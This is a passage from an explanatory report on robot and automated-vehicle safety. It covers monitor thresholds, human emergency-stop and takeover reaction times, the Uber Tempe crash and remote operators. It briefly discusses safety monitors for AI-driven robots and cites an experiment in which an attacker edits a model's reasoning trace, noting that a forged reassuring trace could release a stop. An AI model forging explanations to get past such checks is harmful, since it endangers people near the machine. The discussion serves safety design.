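The more sensitive threshold is the best choice if flags only slow the robot, but if every flag stops it, that threshold leads to three times as much loss as having no monitor. Karnik and colleagues set TRUST's threshold to maximise balanced accuracy, the average of the share of wrong traces flagged and the share of correct traces passed. Balanced accuracy doesn't account for how rare hazards are or how much loss an alarm causes, so anyone using the score to stop a robot would need to choose the threshold again.

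Slowing down won't prevent every accident, but it gives the robot time for a second check. Suppose the second check catches 90% of the hazards flagged by the first and also flags 2% of harmless cases. Of 119 false alarms, about 2.4 would remain, alongside 0.9 true ones. When both checks raise an alarm, the probability of a hazard is therefore 27%, well above the 2.7% needed for a stop. Requiring both checks to agree lowers the share of hazards caught from 86.4% to 78%. This calculation works only if the checks make different mistakes, so the second one should use another sensor or a model with different training.

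Injuries shouldn't be converted into seconds for this calculation. The protective stop protects people near the robot, so its threshold shouldn't depend on how much production time is lost when it triggers.

The robot's response to a warning also needs testing. *Runtime Safety Filtering for Two-Terminal Hazards in Robotic Battery Recycling* (2026) compares several responses to the same warnings, for a hazard defined by how close the robot comes to battery terminals. Without a filter, the hazard occurred in 26.9% of trials. Retreating reduced this to about 7%, but correcting the command just enough to stay within the limit left the rate 9 to 14 percentage points higher than retreating did, because the corrected movements kept bringing the robot back to the edge of the danger zone. Retreating isn't always safe, though. *WAtcher* (2026) records some hazards that began during a retreat or a protective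 stop.

### Whether an explanation may cancel a stop

A reassuring explanation should never cancel an emergency stop or a protective stop. If approval from a monitor that catches 86.4% of hazards could release a protective stop, the robot would drive on after about 136 of every 1,000 justified stops. An attacker who can edit the trace, as Trinh and colleagues did in their experiment, could also write a reassuring trace.

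An explanation check may lift only a slowdown that it requested, but it can add a condition for restarting. For example, the robot might need both a clear scanner zone and a scene description that mentions no spill. *Physical AI* treats permission to continue as a separate decision after the fallback, because reaching a safe state doesn't show that the robot can safely finish its task.

For decisions less urgent than a stop, a robot can give an explanation more or less weight depending on how reliable it seems. *C-TRAIL* (2026) describes a driving planner that relies less on a language model's account of the traffic when that account conflicts with measured motion. In a simulated motorway test, the researchers replaced 40% of the model's statements about vehicles' relative positions with random errors. The weight the planner gave the account fell from 0.87 to 0.43 over six time steps. Because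 the wrong account still had some influence during those steps, this method can't replace a stop, though it can help choose a route.

### Hazards that no distance sensor measures

The best argument for using explanations is that they can describe hazards a laser scanner can't identify. *Harness Robotic OS* (2026) describes a four-legged robot that patrols a residential area and sends alerts to staff. A vision-language model on the robot detected 95% of blocked fire passages, 88% of cases of standing water and 85% of damaged public facilities, with false positives below 5%. The reported missed-detection rate is also below 5%, which is hard to reconcile with the detection rates for water and damage.

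These descriptions have to be true but not faithful to the planner's reasoning, and they can come from a model that plays no part in planning. Manalu and colleagues found some evidence that models are better at describing things accurately than at explaining their actions. When a trace named an object and they erased that object from the camera images, the new trace no longer mentioned it, but the path didn't always follow the new reasoning.

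Explanations can also be useful when the robot isn't moving. *Explainable AI for Safe and Trustworthy Autonomous Driving* (Kuznietsov, Gyevnar and colleagues, 2024) lists monitoring as one of five uses of explanations; another is validating a model. An engineer who uses a heat map to look for faults before the robot goes into service can investigate a false lead without stopping anything.

While the robot is driving, a scene description can tighten an override constraint, such as the speed limit. Suppose the example robot's camera shows water on the floor ahead, and the wet floor would reduce the robot's braking from 2 m/s² to 1 m/s². At full speed, its stopping distance would grow from 0.96 m to 1.60 m. If the description "standing water ahead" lowers the speed limit to 1.2 m/s before the robot reaches the water, the stopping distance stays at 0.96 m. A false report that slows the robot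 over 10 m of aisle adds about two seconds to the trip. At the detection rate reported for the patrol robot, the description would miss about one puddle in eight. Where spills are common, the protective zone should therefore be large enough for the robot to stop from full speed on a wet floor.

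## How quickly people press an emergency stop

When sensors and checks miss a leaning pallet, someone nearby may notice it and press the emergency stop. The robot keeps moving while that person responds. *Systems Considerations on Robot End Effector Speed as a Risk Factor* (Etherton, 1987) adds up five periods: the person's time to perceive, decide and move, then the time the robot's controller and brakes need. The example robot travels 0.96 m during the controller and braking periods.

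Few studies have measured how quickly people press an emergency stop, and most of the measurements date from the 1980s, after industrial robots had killed several workers. Beauchamp and Stobbe (1995), in *Review of experimental studies on human-robot system situations and their design implications*, found only 11 experiments on how people perform around robots.

### Perceiving, deciding and moving

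Helander, Karwan and Etherton (1987), in *A Model of Human Reaction Time to Dangerous Robot Arm Movements*, write the response time as a sum:

T = Tp + Td + Tm

Tp is the time a person needs to perceive the dangerous movement, Td the time to decide whether to press, and Tm the time to move a hand to the button. A robot at distance d that approaches at speed v arrives after d/v seconds, so T has to be shorter than that. (The paper prints this fraction upside down.)

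Perception typically takes 50 to 200 ms, and longer if the movement is hard to see. In the model, perception time (Tp) falls from an upper limit of perhaps 300 ms towards a minimum of perhaps 50 ms as the movement becomes more noticeable. How noticeable it is depends on the arm's speed and size, its contrast with the background, and how much attention the person's own work requires.

For the hand movement, the model uses Fitts's law, which relates the time to hit a target to its distance D and its size S:

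Tm = k × log₂(D/S + 0.5)

The constant k is about 70 to 120 ms. If someone's hand is 30 cm from a button 3 cm wide, the movement takes between 0.24 and 0.41 s. Doubling the button's width saves as much time as halving the distance, because the movement time depends on the ratio of distance to width. Either change saves roughly 0.1 s, in which the example robot travels about 0.15 m.

A person can also fail by deciding that nothing is wrong. Helander and colleagues describe this with signal detection theory, which deals with telling a signal (here, a dangerous movement) from noise (a normal one) when the two look alike. The theory separates how well a person can tell them apart from how much evidence that person requires before pressing. Better lighting and training improve the ability to tell them apart. The evidence required should depend on how rare dangerous movements are and what each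 mistake costs:

β = (1 − p)/p × cost of a false stop / cost of a miss

Here p is the share of movements that are dangerous. Pressing the stop makes sense once the observed movement is at least β times as likely in a dangerous case as in a normal one. Suppose one movement in 1,000 would knock over a pallet and, as before, a false stop loses 300 s and a miss loses 10,800 s. Then β is about 28, which corresponds to the 2.7% hazard probability calculated earlier for an automatic stop.

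If the worker expects trouble for stopping the robot without good reason, and a false stop therefore feels ten times as bad, β rises to about 280 and the worker waits until the probability of a hazard is 22%. Helander and Karwan (1987) warn in *Human Motor Reactions to Dangerous Motions in Robot Operations*, a longer report on the same project, that pressure to "keep the line moving" can have this effect. People usually choose a less extreme β than the theoretical optimum, so real workers might press somewhat sooner than calculated here.

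The model was a plan for experiments, and its developers hadn't yet measured the three parts separately.

### Experiments with robot arms

The most useful figures come from a 1984 experiment by Sugimoto and colleagues. Eleven people each pressed a button on a teach pendant, the handheld device for programming robots, to make a robot arm rise. The arm moved towards them instead, as if they had pressed the wrong button. On average, they reacted 0.53 s after the arm began to move. Two standard deviations above that average is 1.42 s.

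The two accounts of this experiment disagree about whether participants pushed a stop button (Helander and colleagues) or let go of the button they were already holding (Helander and Karwan). If they let go, the 0.53 s includes no time for reaching, so pressing a separate emergency stop would take longer.

The 1.42 s figure is also not a reliable upper limit on likely response times. The figures imply a standard deviation of about 0.45 s, and a normal distribution with that spread would put 12% of the responses before the arm moved. The times were therefore probably lopsided, with a few very slow responses, and a group of eleven is too small to show how slow responses can get.

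In the pilot experiment by Helander and colleagues, nine men aged 20 to 60 watched an arm travel to a target and back 20 to 30 times. On three of those trips the arm went past the target, and the men had to hit a large button.

| Arm speed | Average response time | Distance past the target |
|---|---|---|
| 15 cm/s | 400 ms | 6 cm |
| 25 cm/s | 310 ms | about 7.5 cm |
| 45 cm/s | 250 ms | 10.9 cm |

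The men responded sooner to the faster arm, probably because they could see more quickly that it had gone too far, but it still travelled farther than the slower arm. The figures are roughly consistent with a person needing to see about 3.5 cm of overrun and then taking another 0.16 s to stop the arm. They are not a sound basis for predicting responses to a warehouse robot moving several times as fast.

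In *Experimental Evaluation of Emergency Stop Buttons on Hand-Held Teach Pendants*, Collins (1989) had twelve men hold down a touch pad while they watched a robot work. When the robot moved erratically, they released the pad and pressed the emergency stop. Timing started when the hand left the pad, so the results exclude the time taken to notice the movement and decide to respond. Collins tested ten button positions and two button sizes. Average times ranged from 0.110 s for a one-inch button on the front of the pendant to 0.169 s for a half-inch button on its left side.

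An average response time also leaves out anyone who never presses. *Safe manual control of slow-moving industrial robots* (1987) suggests that failing to press may be the bigger problem, because technicians are often too absorbed in their work to notice an unexpected movement. Etherton's 1988 study, *Robot Safety Experiment Varying Robot Speed and Contrast with Human Decision Cost*, therefore measured both how far the robot arm overran and how often people failed to respond to a movement they should have detected. Nine male volunteers in their twenties or aged 30 watched for unexpected movements at several slow speeds.

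*A study of human performance in the event of an unexpected robot motion* (Beauchamp, 1989), a West Virginia University thesis, also tested people whose attention was divided. Five students and four industrial workers monitored a robot while doing another task. Beauchamp varied the lighting, noise, contrast, task difficulty, arm speed and the movement's starting point in the field of view. The arm travelled farther before people responded when it moved faster, when the other task was harder, when the movement began at the edge of their view, or when the light was as dim as 10 lux. Above 100 lux, which is modest indoor lighting, extra light made no difference.

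### What the times mean for the example robot

At 1.6 m/s, the person's response can take up more distance than the machine's. The table assumes the button acts as quickly as the scanner.

| Response time | Distance before the press | Total until the robot stops |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 s, fastest average in the 1987 pilot | 0.40 m | 1.36 m |
| 0.53 s, average in Sugimoto's experiment | 0.85 m | 1.81 m |
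| 1.42 s, two standard deviations above that average | 2.27 m | 3.23 m |

Suppose a colleague is watching when someone steps out 2 m ahead of the robot and stands still. If the colleague presses the stop after 0.53 s, the robot stops 0.19 m short of the person, which is less than the intended 0.3 m clearance. If the colleague takes 1.42 s, the robot has already hit the person, because it covers the 2 m in 1.25 s without braking. To keep the full clearance with a 1.42 s response, the robot would have to approach the shelf at about 0.9 m/s.

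These figures apply only if the colleague is within arm's reach of a button. If the colleague has to walk there at 1.6 m/s, the robot travels another metre for every metre walked.

### Why real responses are probably slower

The volunteers knew that something would go wrong and that their job was to react. Collins told participants that the robot had been installed only 30 days before and often malfunctioned, and had them practise 20 stops before the measurements began. The men in the 1987 pilot also practised, and then saw a dangerous movement on about one in every seven to ten trips.

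A warehouse worker may go months without seeing a dangerous robot movement. If the share of dangerous movements falls from one in ten to one in 1,000, the evidence needed before pressing rises by a factor of 111 under the formula for β, even if the costs stay the same. The worker is also likely to be doing something else, perhaps with both hands full.

Newer experiments with less prepared people mostly measure reactions other than pressing a button. In *Modeling Human Response to Robot Errors for Timely Error Detection* (Stiber, Taylor and Huang, 2022), 23 people believed they had programmed a robot arm to unpack boxes, and the arm unexpectedly dropped one. Their faces first changed an average of 0.5 s after the error became unmistakable (standard deviation 0.68 s). Two people showed no visible reaction, although everyone said afterwards that they had noticed the error. The first facial reaction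 took about as long as the entire response in Sugimoto's experiment, although the two experiments started timing at different points.

Stiber and colleagues wanted software to detect errors from people's faces, which would avoid the wait for a hand movement. Their program took about 3.25 s to detect the error, and the example robot would travel 5.2 m in that time. The program also raised 0.61 false alarms per trial, so it can't replace a button.

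Krüger, Tanneberg and colleagues (2025), in *Mirror Eyes*, asked 33 people to say "stop" if a robot carried out an instruction wrongly. When the robot went for the wrong object, they spoke after 5.52 s on average. When the robot's screen eyes also showed a reflection of the object it was looking at, the average fell to 4.66 s. The times appear to run from the start of the robot's action, before anyone could have spotted the mistake, so they aren't comparable with the older ones. But the gain of almost a second suggests that a robot can help people stop it earlier by showing where it is about to go. For example, a warehouse robot could project its next turn onto the floor.

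No one seems to have published response times for untrained staff stopping a moving warehouse robot. Until someone measures them, 1.42 s is a more sensible planning figure than 0.53 s, but even the slower figure is for a person who is watching.

### Reluctance to press

Nobody in the experiments lost anything by stopping the robot, but people outside the laboratory often do. *Somatic Safety* (Benford, Caleb-Solly and colleagues, 2025) describes workshops in which professional dancers improvised in close contact with robot arms while other team members sat beside emergency stop buttons. In one dance, an arm swung down and touched a dancer's back. The woman at the button looked distressed and had her hand over the button, but she didn't press it. She said afterwards that she had wondered, "should I make the decision to shut it down?", and that the dancer seemed to be taking the risk on purpose.

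During another session, the team accidentally played back a movement recorded on a different robot. For about ten seconds, people in the room looked at each other, shifted position and made concerned noises. The arm then changed direction towards a resting dancer's legs, and about two seconds later the operator pressed the emergency stop. She had been watching closely with her hand ready, but she worried more about spoiling the dance than about stopping too late, and she was unsure whether she had pressed the button properly.

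Both moments come from an unusual workplace, and the video times are accurate only to about a second. Still, they show that a trained person with a hand on the button can take much longer to decide than any laboratory average. The example robot travels 3.2 m in two seconds.

Experience may add to the delay. *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026) describes people who supervised a mobile robot and could step in when it had trouble. Novices reacted to obvious signs, such as the robot standing still, while experienced operators gave it more time. One participant waited 10 to 20 s when the robot got stuck against a wall, because it sometimes freed itself. Waiting is reasonable for a stuck robot, but the habit could be dangerous if the robot is pushing against a person.

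People would probably hesitate less to press a stop if it caused less disruption. Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, argues that an intervention should not end a process completely, as an emergency stop does, and proposes interfaces that let people interrupt or adjust the process temporarily. The automatic process resumes after a set time or a certain event. Herrmann's example is a driver who pauses an automatic parking manoeuvre while a group of small children walks past.

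A pause button would have suited the ten seconds in the dance studio when people were uneasy but not yet sure of the danger. However, someone might press it in a real emergency instead of the emergency stop. An ordinary stop button can be far less reliable than the emergency stop, as on MiR's robots, and a robot that resumes automatically could drive into a person who has just bent down beside it. The two buttons should therefore look different and be placed apart, and staff should learn to use the emergency stop whenever someone could be hurt. Managers can help by never blaming anyone for a false stop.

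### When nobody can find or reach the stop

The person in danger is often the person least able to press the emergency stop. *Robot-related fatality involving a U.S. manufacturing plant employee* (Sanderson, Collins and McGlothlin, 1986) reports an investigation of the first publicly documented robot death in the United States. In July 1984, a robot pinned an experienced operator against a steel pole that the company had installed to limit the arm's movement. The robot stalled but kept pressing on his chest. His nearest colleague couldn't see where he was pinned and went to look only because an air hose had been hissing for 10 to 15 minutes.

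Colleagues then tried several times to free him with the robot's teach pendant, but succeeded only after fetching a second pendant from another robot. He died five days later. A faster button press would have helped only if someone had been watching. Once he was trapped, cutting the power might not have released him, so staff also need a practised way to move a stopped robot off a person.

Poor placement can put the stop out of reach even during routine work. In a factory that Helander and Karwan studied, an operator cleaned the tip of a welding robot about 30 times a day and could not reach the emergency stop from the cleaning position.

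In early 2026, untrained staff struggled to stop a dancing humanoid robot that was knocking plates and chopsticks off a table at a Haidilao restaurant in Cupertino, California. Someone had accidentally switched it to a more vigorous dance, according to *Dancing humanoid robot loses control, knocks over tableware* (Ngo, 2026). The Daily Beast's *Restaurant Staff Struggle to Restrain Dancing Robot Causing Dining Room Chaos* describes three employees holding on to the robot while fumbling with a remote control. One employee seems to be trying to stop it with a phone, and it's unclear whether the robot had an emergency stop, according to TechCentral.ie's *The robot didn't go rogue*. If it had one, the employees either didn't know about it or couldn't reach it.

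### Buttons and enabling switches

Collins recommends putting the emergency stop on the same face of the pendant as the other keys and making it wider than half an inch. The best and worst buttons in the experiment differed by 0.059 s, or 0.09 m of travel for the example robot. This gain is worthwhile, but having a button nearby matters far more. If wall buttons are 20 m apart along an aisle, a person halfway between them needs more than six seconds to walk to one. A button on the robot is no better for someone behind it as it drives away, and someone in front has to reach towards the danger. Staff who regularly work among the robots may therefore need a wearable wireless stop.

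The button should also work the same way on every machine. The operators Helander and Karwan interviewed found it confusing to use two pendants with different layouts. The keys on one pendant gave no sensation when pressed, so users couldn't tell whether a press had registered. The button operator in the dance study had a similar doubt, and Benford and colleagues suggest practising in advance to learn how the button feels. A short drill with a moving robot would teach this and show which buttons people can't find.

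With an enabling switch, nobody has to reach for a stop button. The robot can move only while a person holds the switch, so letting go stops it. Many modern versions have three positions and allow movement only in the middle one, because a startled person may clench a hand instead of opening it. The switch also stops the robot if the user falls and drops the pendant. In most other cases, the user still has to notice the danger. The switch is useful only when someone is guiding the robot by hand, which rules out a warehouse robot on its normal rounds.

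### Slow speeds for teaching

People who program or repair a robot often have to stand within its reach while it moves. *Safe manual control of slow-moving industrial robots* reports that 27 of 36 robot injuries in Sweden happened during adjustment, repair or programming. In the 1980s, American and international standards limited the arm's speed to 25 cm/s during such work, a limit that Helander and Karwan call "clearly arbitrary".

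Japanese guidance recommended 14 cm/s, based on Sugimoto's experiment, because a worker's face might be 20 cm from the arm, and an arm at that speed travels just under 20 cm in 1.42 s. Beauchamp recommended a maximum of 17 cm/s for robots without an enabling switch. The table compares the three speeds and excludes the arm's braking distance.

| Arm speed | Time to cover 20 cm | Travel in 0.53 s | Travel in 1.42 s |
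|---|---|---|---|
| 14 cm/s | 1.43 s | 7 cm | 20 cm |
| 17 cm/s | 1.18 s | 9 cm | 24 cm |
| 25 cm/s | 0.80 s | 13 cm | 36 cm |

At 25 cm/s, an average response is fast enough but a slow one is not. Even 14 cm/s leaves almost no room for the arm to brake after a 1.42 s response.

Slowing the arm may also tempt people to stand closer. Helander and Karwan describe an experiment by Nagamachi in which students stood as close to an approaching arm as they considered safe. The median distance was 19.5 cm at 46 cm/s, but only 1.3 cm at 14 cm/s. If the arm had kept coming, it would have reached them after 0.42 s at the higher speed and 0.09 s at the lower one. Helander and Karwan caution that students in a laboratory may have felt safer than workers would. Still, a speed limit protects people only if they also keep their distance, so training should cover both speed and distance.

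A technician who guides the example robot by hand at 0.25 m/s has more margin. Even after a 1.42 s response, the robot stops within 0.42 m, so a technician who stays at least 0.72 m in front of it keeps the full clearance.

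## How quickly people take over when the robot asks for help

Someone who presses an emergency stop has usually noticed the danger on their own. A robot can also send a takeover request, which is a signal for a person to take control or make a decision. That person may be reading, holding a phone or helping another robot when the request arrives.

Nearly all measurements of how quickly people take over come from drivers of automated cars, mostly in simulators. A warehouse supervisor with other work to do is more like a driver using level 3 automation (on a scale from 0 to 5), who may look away until the car issues a request to take over. At level 2, the driver must watch the road all the time.

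### From first touch to a correct decision

*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a review of 100 articles, reports that researchers disagree about when a takeover ends. Some count it as complete when the driver puts both hands on the wheel or presses a button. Others wait for the first deliberate input, usually a steering angle above 2° or a brake pedal pressed by more than 10%. The time drivers take to first touch the wheel varies little between situations, perhaps because reaching for it is largely a reflex. A quick touch is therefore poor evidence that the driver has understood the scene.

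*Why Do I Have to Take Over Control?* (Wiehr, Hirsch and colleagues, 2021) cites earlier experiments that show how far apart the stages of a takeover can be.

| What the driver has done | Time after the request |
|---|---|
| Looked at the road | 3–4 s |
| Put hands on the wheel and feet on the pedals, and pressed a button to confirm | 7–8 s |
| Glanced at the mirror and instruments | 12–15 s |
| Regained stable control of the car | about 40 s |

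Huang and Pitts, in *Takeover requests for automated driving*, found that drivers who had less warning took over faster but less well. A driver can quickly regain full control of the car and still make the wrong decision, such as swerving into the next lane. Similarly, a warehouse supervisor might tap "continue" two seconds after a robot's request without looking at the camera picture.

### What makes takeovers faster or slower

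The largest collection of measurements is in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019), which combines 520 average takeover times from 129 studies with 4,556 participants. Takeover time ran from the request, or from a visible critical event, to the moment the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. The mean of these averages was 2.72 s, and they ranged from 0.69 s to 19.79 s. Their standard deviation, 1.45 s, describes the spread between groups of drivers, not between individuals.

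The table shows how much the average changed when researchers varied one condition within the same study.

| Change | Effect on average takeover time |
|---|---|
| More time available | +1.35 s |
| Holding a device such as a phone or tablet | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed beforehand | +1.19 s |
| Other traffic nearby | +0.49 s |
| Looking at something else, hands free | +0.29 s |
| Request given, compared with none | −0.58 s |
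| Second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 s |
| Sound or vibration instead of a visual signal alone | −1.41 s |

The rows for closed eyes, traffic, and sound or vibration rest on five or fewer studies each.

People in the first row respond later when they have more time because they can wait, and they use the time to check the mirrors or sit up properly. The extra time doesn't make them less able to respond. In one experiment that Liang and colleagues list, drivers with 3 s available took 2.07 s on average, and drivers with 11 s took 3.47 s. The fast averages from emergencies show how quickly people can respond under pressure, so designers shouldn't treat them as the time people need.

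Holding a device slows takeover partly because people can take longer to move their arms back to the controls than to understand the signal. *Non-driving-related tasks and drivers' takeover time* (2024), a meta-analysis of 42 papers, found that tasks occupying the eyes, mind and hands delayed drivers more than tasks occupying only the eyes and mind. Carrying a box probably delays a warehouse worker in the same way that holding a tablet delays a driver.

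Practice also affects how quickly people take over. Most of the 129 studies tested each driver more than once, so their averages, like those from the emergency stop experiments, include people who had just practiced. Alerts that indicate the direction of the hazard did not clearly change takeover time, though they may improve what people do next. Zhang and colleagues also found no consistent effect of age, and suggest that older drivers may compensate by driving more cautiously.

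Only five of the studies used a real car. The studies also excluded drivers who never responded from their averages, which makes those averages too low. Liang and colleagues calculated an average of 1.14 s for 1,143 takeovers on real roads reported by four manufacturers, but the drivers were probably test drivers paid to watch for trouble. Simulator studies are better evidence of which conditions slow people down than of exactly how long people take, especially for robots that aren't cars.

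### Why the average is a poor time budget

The time budget is the time between the robot's request and the moment it can no longer manage alone. A budget equal to the average takeover time would be too short for nearly half of all drivers. The share is below half because a few very slow drivers pull the average above the median, the time within which half the drivers have responded. In studies that reported both figures, the average was about 12% higher than the median.

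A log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms of the times follow a bell curve, has this lopsided shape. With an average of 2.72 s and that 12% difference, the median is 2.42 s and the standard deviation between individuals is about 1.4 s. That spread is plausible, because the groups that Liang and colleagues list have standard deviations between a quarter and six tenths of their averages. The table shows how many drivers would miss each time budget and how far the example robot would travel in that time at full speed.

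| Time budget | Drivers who respond too late | Distance at 1.6 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 2.42 s (median) | 50% | 3.9 m |
| 2.72 s (average) | 40% | 4.4 m |
| 5 s | 7% | 8.0 m |
| 7 s | 1.4% | 11.2 m |
| 10 s | 0.16% | 16.0 m |

In a warehouse with 100 requests a day, people would miss the 7 s budget about 1.4 times a day and the 10 s budget about once every six days.

These figures are optimistic. The distribution assumes that everyone responds eventually. If one person in 50 is asleep, has left the desk or has a broken headset, about 2.2% of requests fail even with a 10 s budget, and extending it to 20 s hardly helps. Zhang and colleagues warn that such extreme cases may cause the accidents, so their averages can't establish a safe budget. The times in the table also end at the driver's first input, after which the driver may need another half a minute to steer steadily.

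### How much time to allow

Recommended time budgets range from 5 to 15 s in the experiments that Liang and colleagues reviewed. Many experiments use 7 s, but some researchers found that drivers given 7 s still had a poor grasp of the traffic around them. The right time budget also depends on speed. Researchers in one study judged 7 s too long at 80 km/h but suitable at 100 to 130 km/h.

Liang and colleagues propose a budget that adapts to the situation:

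time budget = predicted takeover time + buffer

The car would predict the takeover time from cameras that watch the driver, the state of the controls and the traffic. A buffer added to the predicted time gives the driver time to act and absorbs errors in the prediction. Across the studies compared, the average takeover time was 2.65 s and the average buffer was 6.00 s, for a total budget of 8.65 s.

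That buffer is a rough guide. Researchers could recommend only buffers close to those they had tested, and one study in the comparison chose 7.5 s after testing only 4.5 and 7.5 s. The studies also judged success differently, some by crashes and others by comfort. In separate experiments that tested buffers of 3 to 6 s, drivers needed at least 4 s to stay within the researchers' limit on collisions.

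More time helps only up to a point. A driver who gets a request long before any visible problem may take it for a false alarm and ignore it. This is a reason for the example robot's request to state when a decision is due, as in "junction blocked, choose a route within 30 seconds".

An adaptive budget would be easier to introduce in a car than in a warehouse, because a car has one driver, in a known seat, in front of a camera. A warehouse robot would have to predict the response of whoever is on duty, who could be at a desk, on a ladder or in the toilet. A fixed budget with a safe default is probably better for the warehouse.

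### Adding a reason to the request

A request can include a reason, such as fog or a blocked lane. Whether this helps depends largely on when the person hears it.

People may react more slowly to an alarm that also gives a reason. In *Multimodal Takeover Requests for Drivers with Hearing Loss* (2026), drivers reacted fastest to a plain alarm and more slowly to one that also gave an instruction or described the situation, probably because they had to work out what the message meant before acting on it. However, the type of message had no overall effect on how long drivers took to assume control.

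Wiehr and colleagues tested early and late explanations for takeover requests with 23 young drivers, who played a puzzle game on a tablet while a simulated car drove towards roadworks. In every drive, a beep signalled the takeover request 15 s before the roadworks. In some drives, a voice announced the request 15 s before the beep, with or without a reason. In others, the voice gave the reason just after the beep, for example that a car ahead had changed lanes three times and its driver might be ill or drunk.

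| Warning | Average rank (1 = best) | Time pressure (scale of 20 points) |
|---|---|---|
| Early notice with a reason | 1.70 | 5.35 |
| Early notice alone | 1.87 | 2.48 |
| Reason after the beep | 2.83 | 5.53 |
| Beep alone | 3.61 | 6.57 |

The drivers clearly preferred early notice to a beep alone, but adding a reason didn't significantly change the ranking. Eight drivers complained that the version with a reason was too long or had too much information. One driver understood the beep but then "forgot because the explanation distracted me". These complaints aren't surprising, because the English version of the message about the erratic car has 35 words, which take about 14 s to say at an ordinary pace, and the driver had 15 s to take over. The study measured preferences and workload, not response times, so it can't show that early notice makes takeovers faster or safer.

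Very short reasons avoid this problem. In Matsuo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *An Educational Human Machine Interface Providing Request-to-Intervene Trigger and Reason Explanation*, 45 drivers in their twenties used a simulated level 3 car that couldn't handle thick fog or sharp curves. The researchers divided them into three groups of 15:

- The first group heard only "Take over! Take over!"
- The second heard the cause as well, such as "Thick fog, take over!"
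- The third heard the same as the second. After each takeover, when they had switched the automation back on, a voice also explained the limit, for example that the car can't recognise lanes when visibility is below 40 m.

After 13 practice drives, the car approached a sharp curve and the takeover request failed to sound. The automation switched off at its limit, and a driver who did nothing would hit the guardrail about 1.5 s later. Most drivers in the third group took over before the automation switched off, while most in the other two groups did not. The third group also had the fewest collisions. On a test of drivers' knowledge of what the car could handle, the groups' median scores were 9, 12 and 13 out of 13.

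The third group took over significantly earlier than the first, but the second group did not, so naming the cause in the alarm seems to have helped less than explaining the limit afterwards. The benefit could be smaller on a real road, because the drivers had no other task to distract them and everyone met the situations in the same order. The experiment also tested whether drivers could anticipate a problem without an alarm, but that test provides no evidence that they respond faster when the alarm works.

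Körber, Bengler and Prasch (2017), in *Why Do I Have to Drive Now?*, gave half of their 40 drivers a reason after each takeover. According to Matsuo and colleagues, the reasons didn't change trust or acceptance. Drivers felt they understood the car better, but the experiment didn't test whether they did. Teaching people before they drive can make their first takeover faster and more successful, but they tend to forget what they learned after a few requests, so explaining once may not be enough. Zhou, Kamijo and colleagues (2021), in *Effects of explanation-based knowledge regarding system functions and driver's roles*, studied such teaching on a test track with 32 younger and 24 older drivers. Matsuo and colleagues cite this work as evidence that drivers who know the car's limits take over earlier and more safely.

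For the example robot, the request should be a sound and two or three words, such as "aisle blocked". The full explanation can follow once the robot has stopped or the person has dealt with the problem. A supervisor who knows why the robot failed at one shelf may notice the next shelf like it before the robot gets there.

### When the person gets no request

The weakest arrangement is to rely on a human fallback to notice every problem. In March 2018, an Uber test car in automated mode struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a dark road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat behind the wheel to take over if the automation failed.

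The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds in its report on the crash.

| Time before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 s | The car's sensors detect Herzberg, but the software never classifies her as a pedestrian |
| 1.2 s | The software recognises that a collision is imminent and, by design, waits one second before reacting |
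| about 1 s | The operator looks up, having looked down for about five seconds |
| 0.2 s | The alarm sounds and the car begins a gentle slowdown |
| 0.02 s | The operator turns the steering wheel |

The operator's phone was streaming a television programme, and the operator had spent about a third of the driving time looking down towards it. The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause and concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It also criticised Uber for assessing risk inadequately, supervising its operators poorly and doing little to counter their tendency to stop watching automation that usually works. Uber had reduced the crew from two people to one in the months before the crash.

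An alarm 0.2 s before impact is too late for a driver to respond, since even the fastest group average in the meta-analysis was 0.69 s. The car was travelling at about 20 m/s and was roughly 110 m away when it first detected Herzberg. Braking at 7 m/s² takes about 29 m, so an alarm at that moment would have left a driver about four seconds to respond, enough for most people in the distribution above. But the software had no basis yet for predicting that she would enter the car's path, and an operator would soon learn to ignore alarms if one sounded for every object beside the road.

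The car could also have braked by itself. Uber had designed the one-second wait to prevent false stops, and it had disabled Volvo's automatic emergency braking whenever its own system was driving. In Volvo's simulations of the crash, the emergency braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations. Uber later removed the wait.

In the meta-analysis, drivers who had to monitor the road (level 2) took over faster than those allowed to look away (higher levels). With other conditions equal, the model's estimates are 1.62 s and 2.15 s. But the experiments were short, and an operator who spends weeks watching a car that rarely fails is much more likely to look away. So is a worker whose only task is to watch the example robot. The robot's safety shouldn't depend on that worker's attention, and its own checks should stay active while the worker watches.

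### Remote operators

A remote operator sees the robot's surroundings through its cameras and may be in another country. In February 2026, US senator Edward Markey asked seven companies that develop automated vehicles how they use remote operators. His office published the answers in *Remote Back Seat Operators*. In most cases, the operators approve a plan or answer a question, and the vehicle does the steering and braking itself. Tesla told the senator that its operators can also drive a car remotely at up to 10 mph.

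The companies gave very different figures for the one-way network delay.

| Company | Usual delay | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms | 500 ms |
| Waymo, operators in the US | 150 ms | Not listed |
| Nuro | 200 ms | Not listed |
| Waymo, operators overseas | 250 ms | Not listed |
| Motional | 300 ms to the operator, 80 ms back | Not listed |
| Zoox | Not listed | 333 ms |
| Aurora, Tesla | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |

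The delay matters most when a person steers remotely. At 10 mph, a car travels 1.3 m during a one-way delay of 300 ms, and another 1.3 m before the operator's correction arrives if the return delay is the same. The Senate report cites research suggesting that 300 ms can make remote driving dangerous. No equivalent limit exists for operators who only give advice.

When a robot asks for advice, the operator's thinking time is probably much longer than the network delay. Suppose the picture takes 0.25 s to arrive, the operator needs 8 s to understand it and choose an answer, and the answer takes 0.25 s to return. The robot then receives advice about a scene that is 8.5 s old, and in that time a person walking at 1.6 m/s covers 13.6 m. Halving the network delay would save only 0.25 s. The companies' published answers don't include the most useful figure, the time from a vehicle's request to a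 correct answer.

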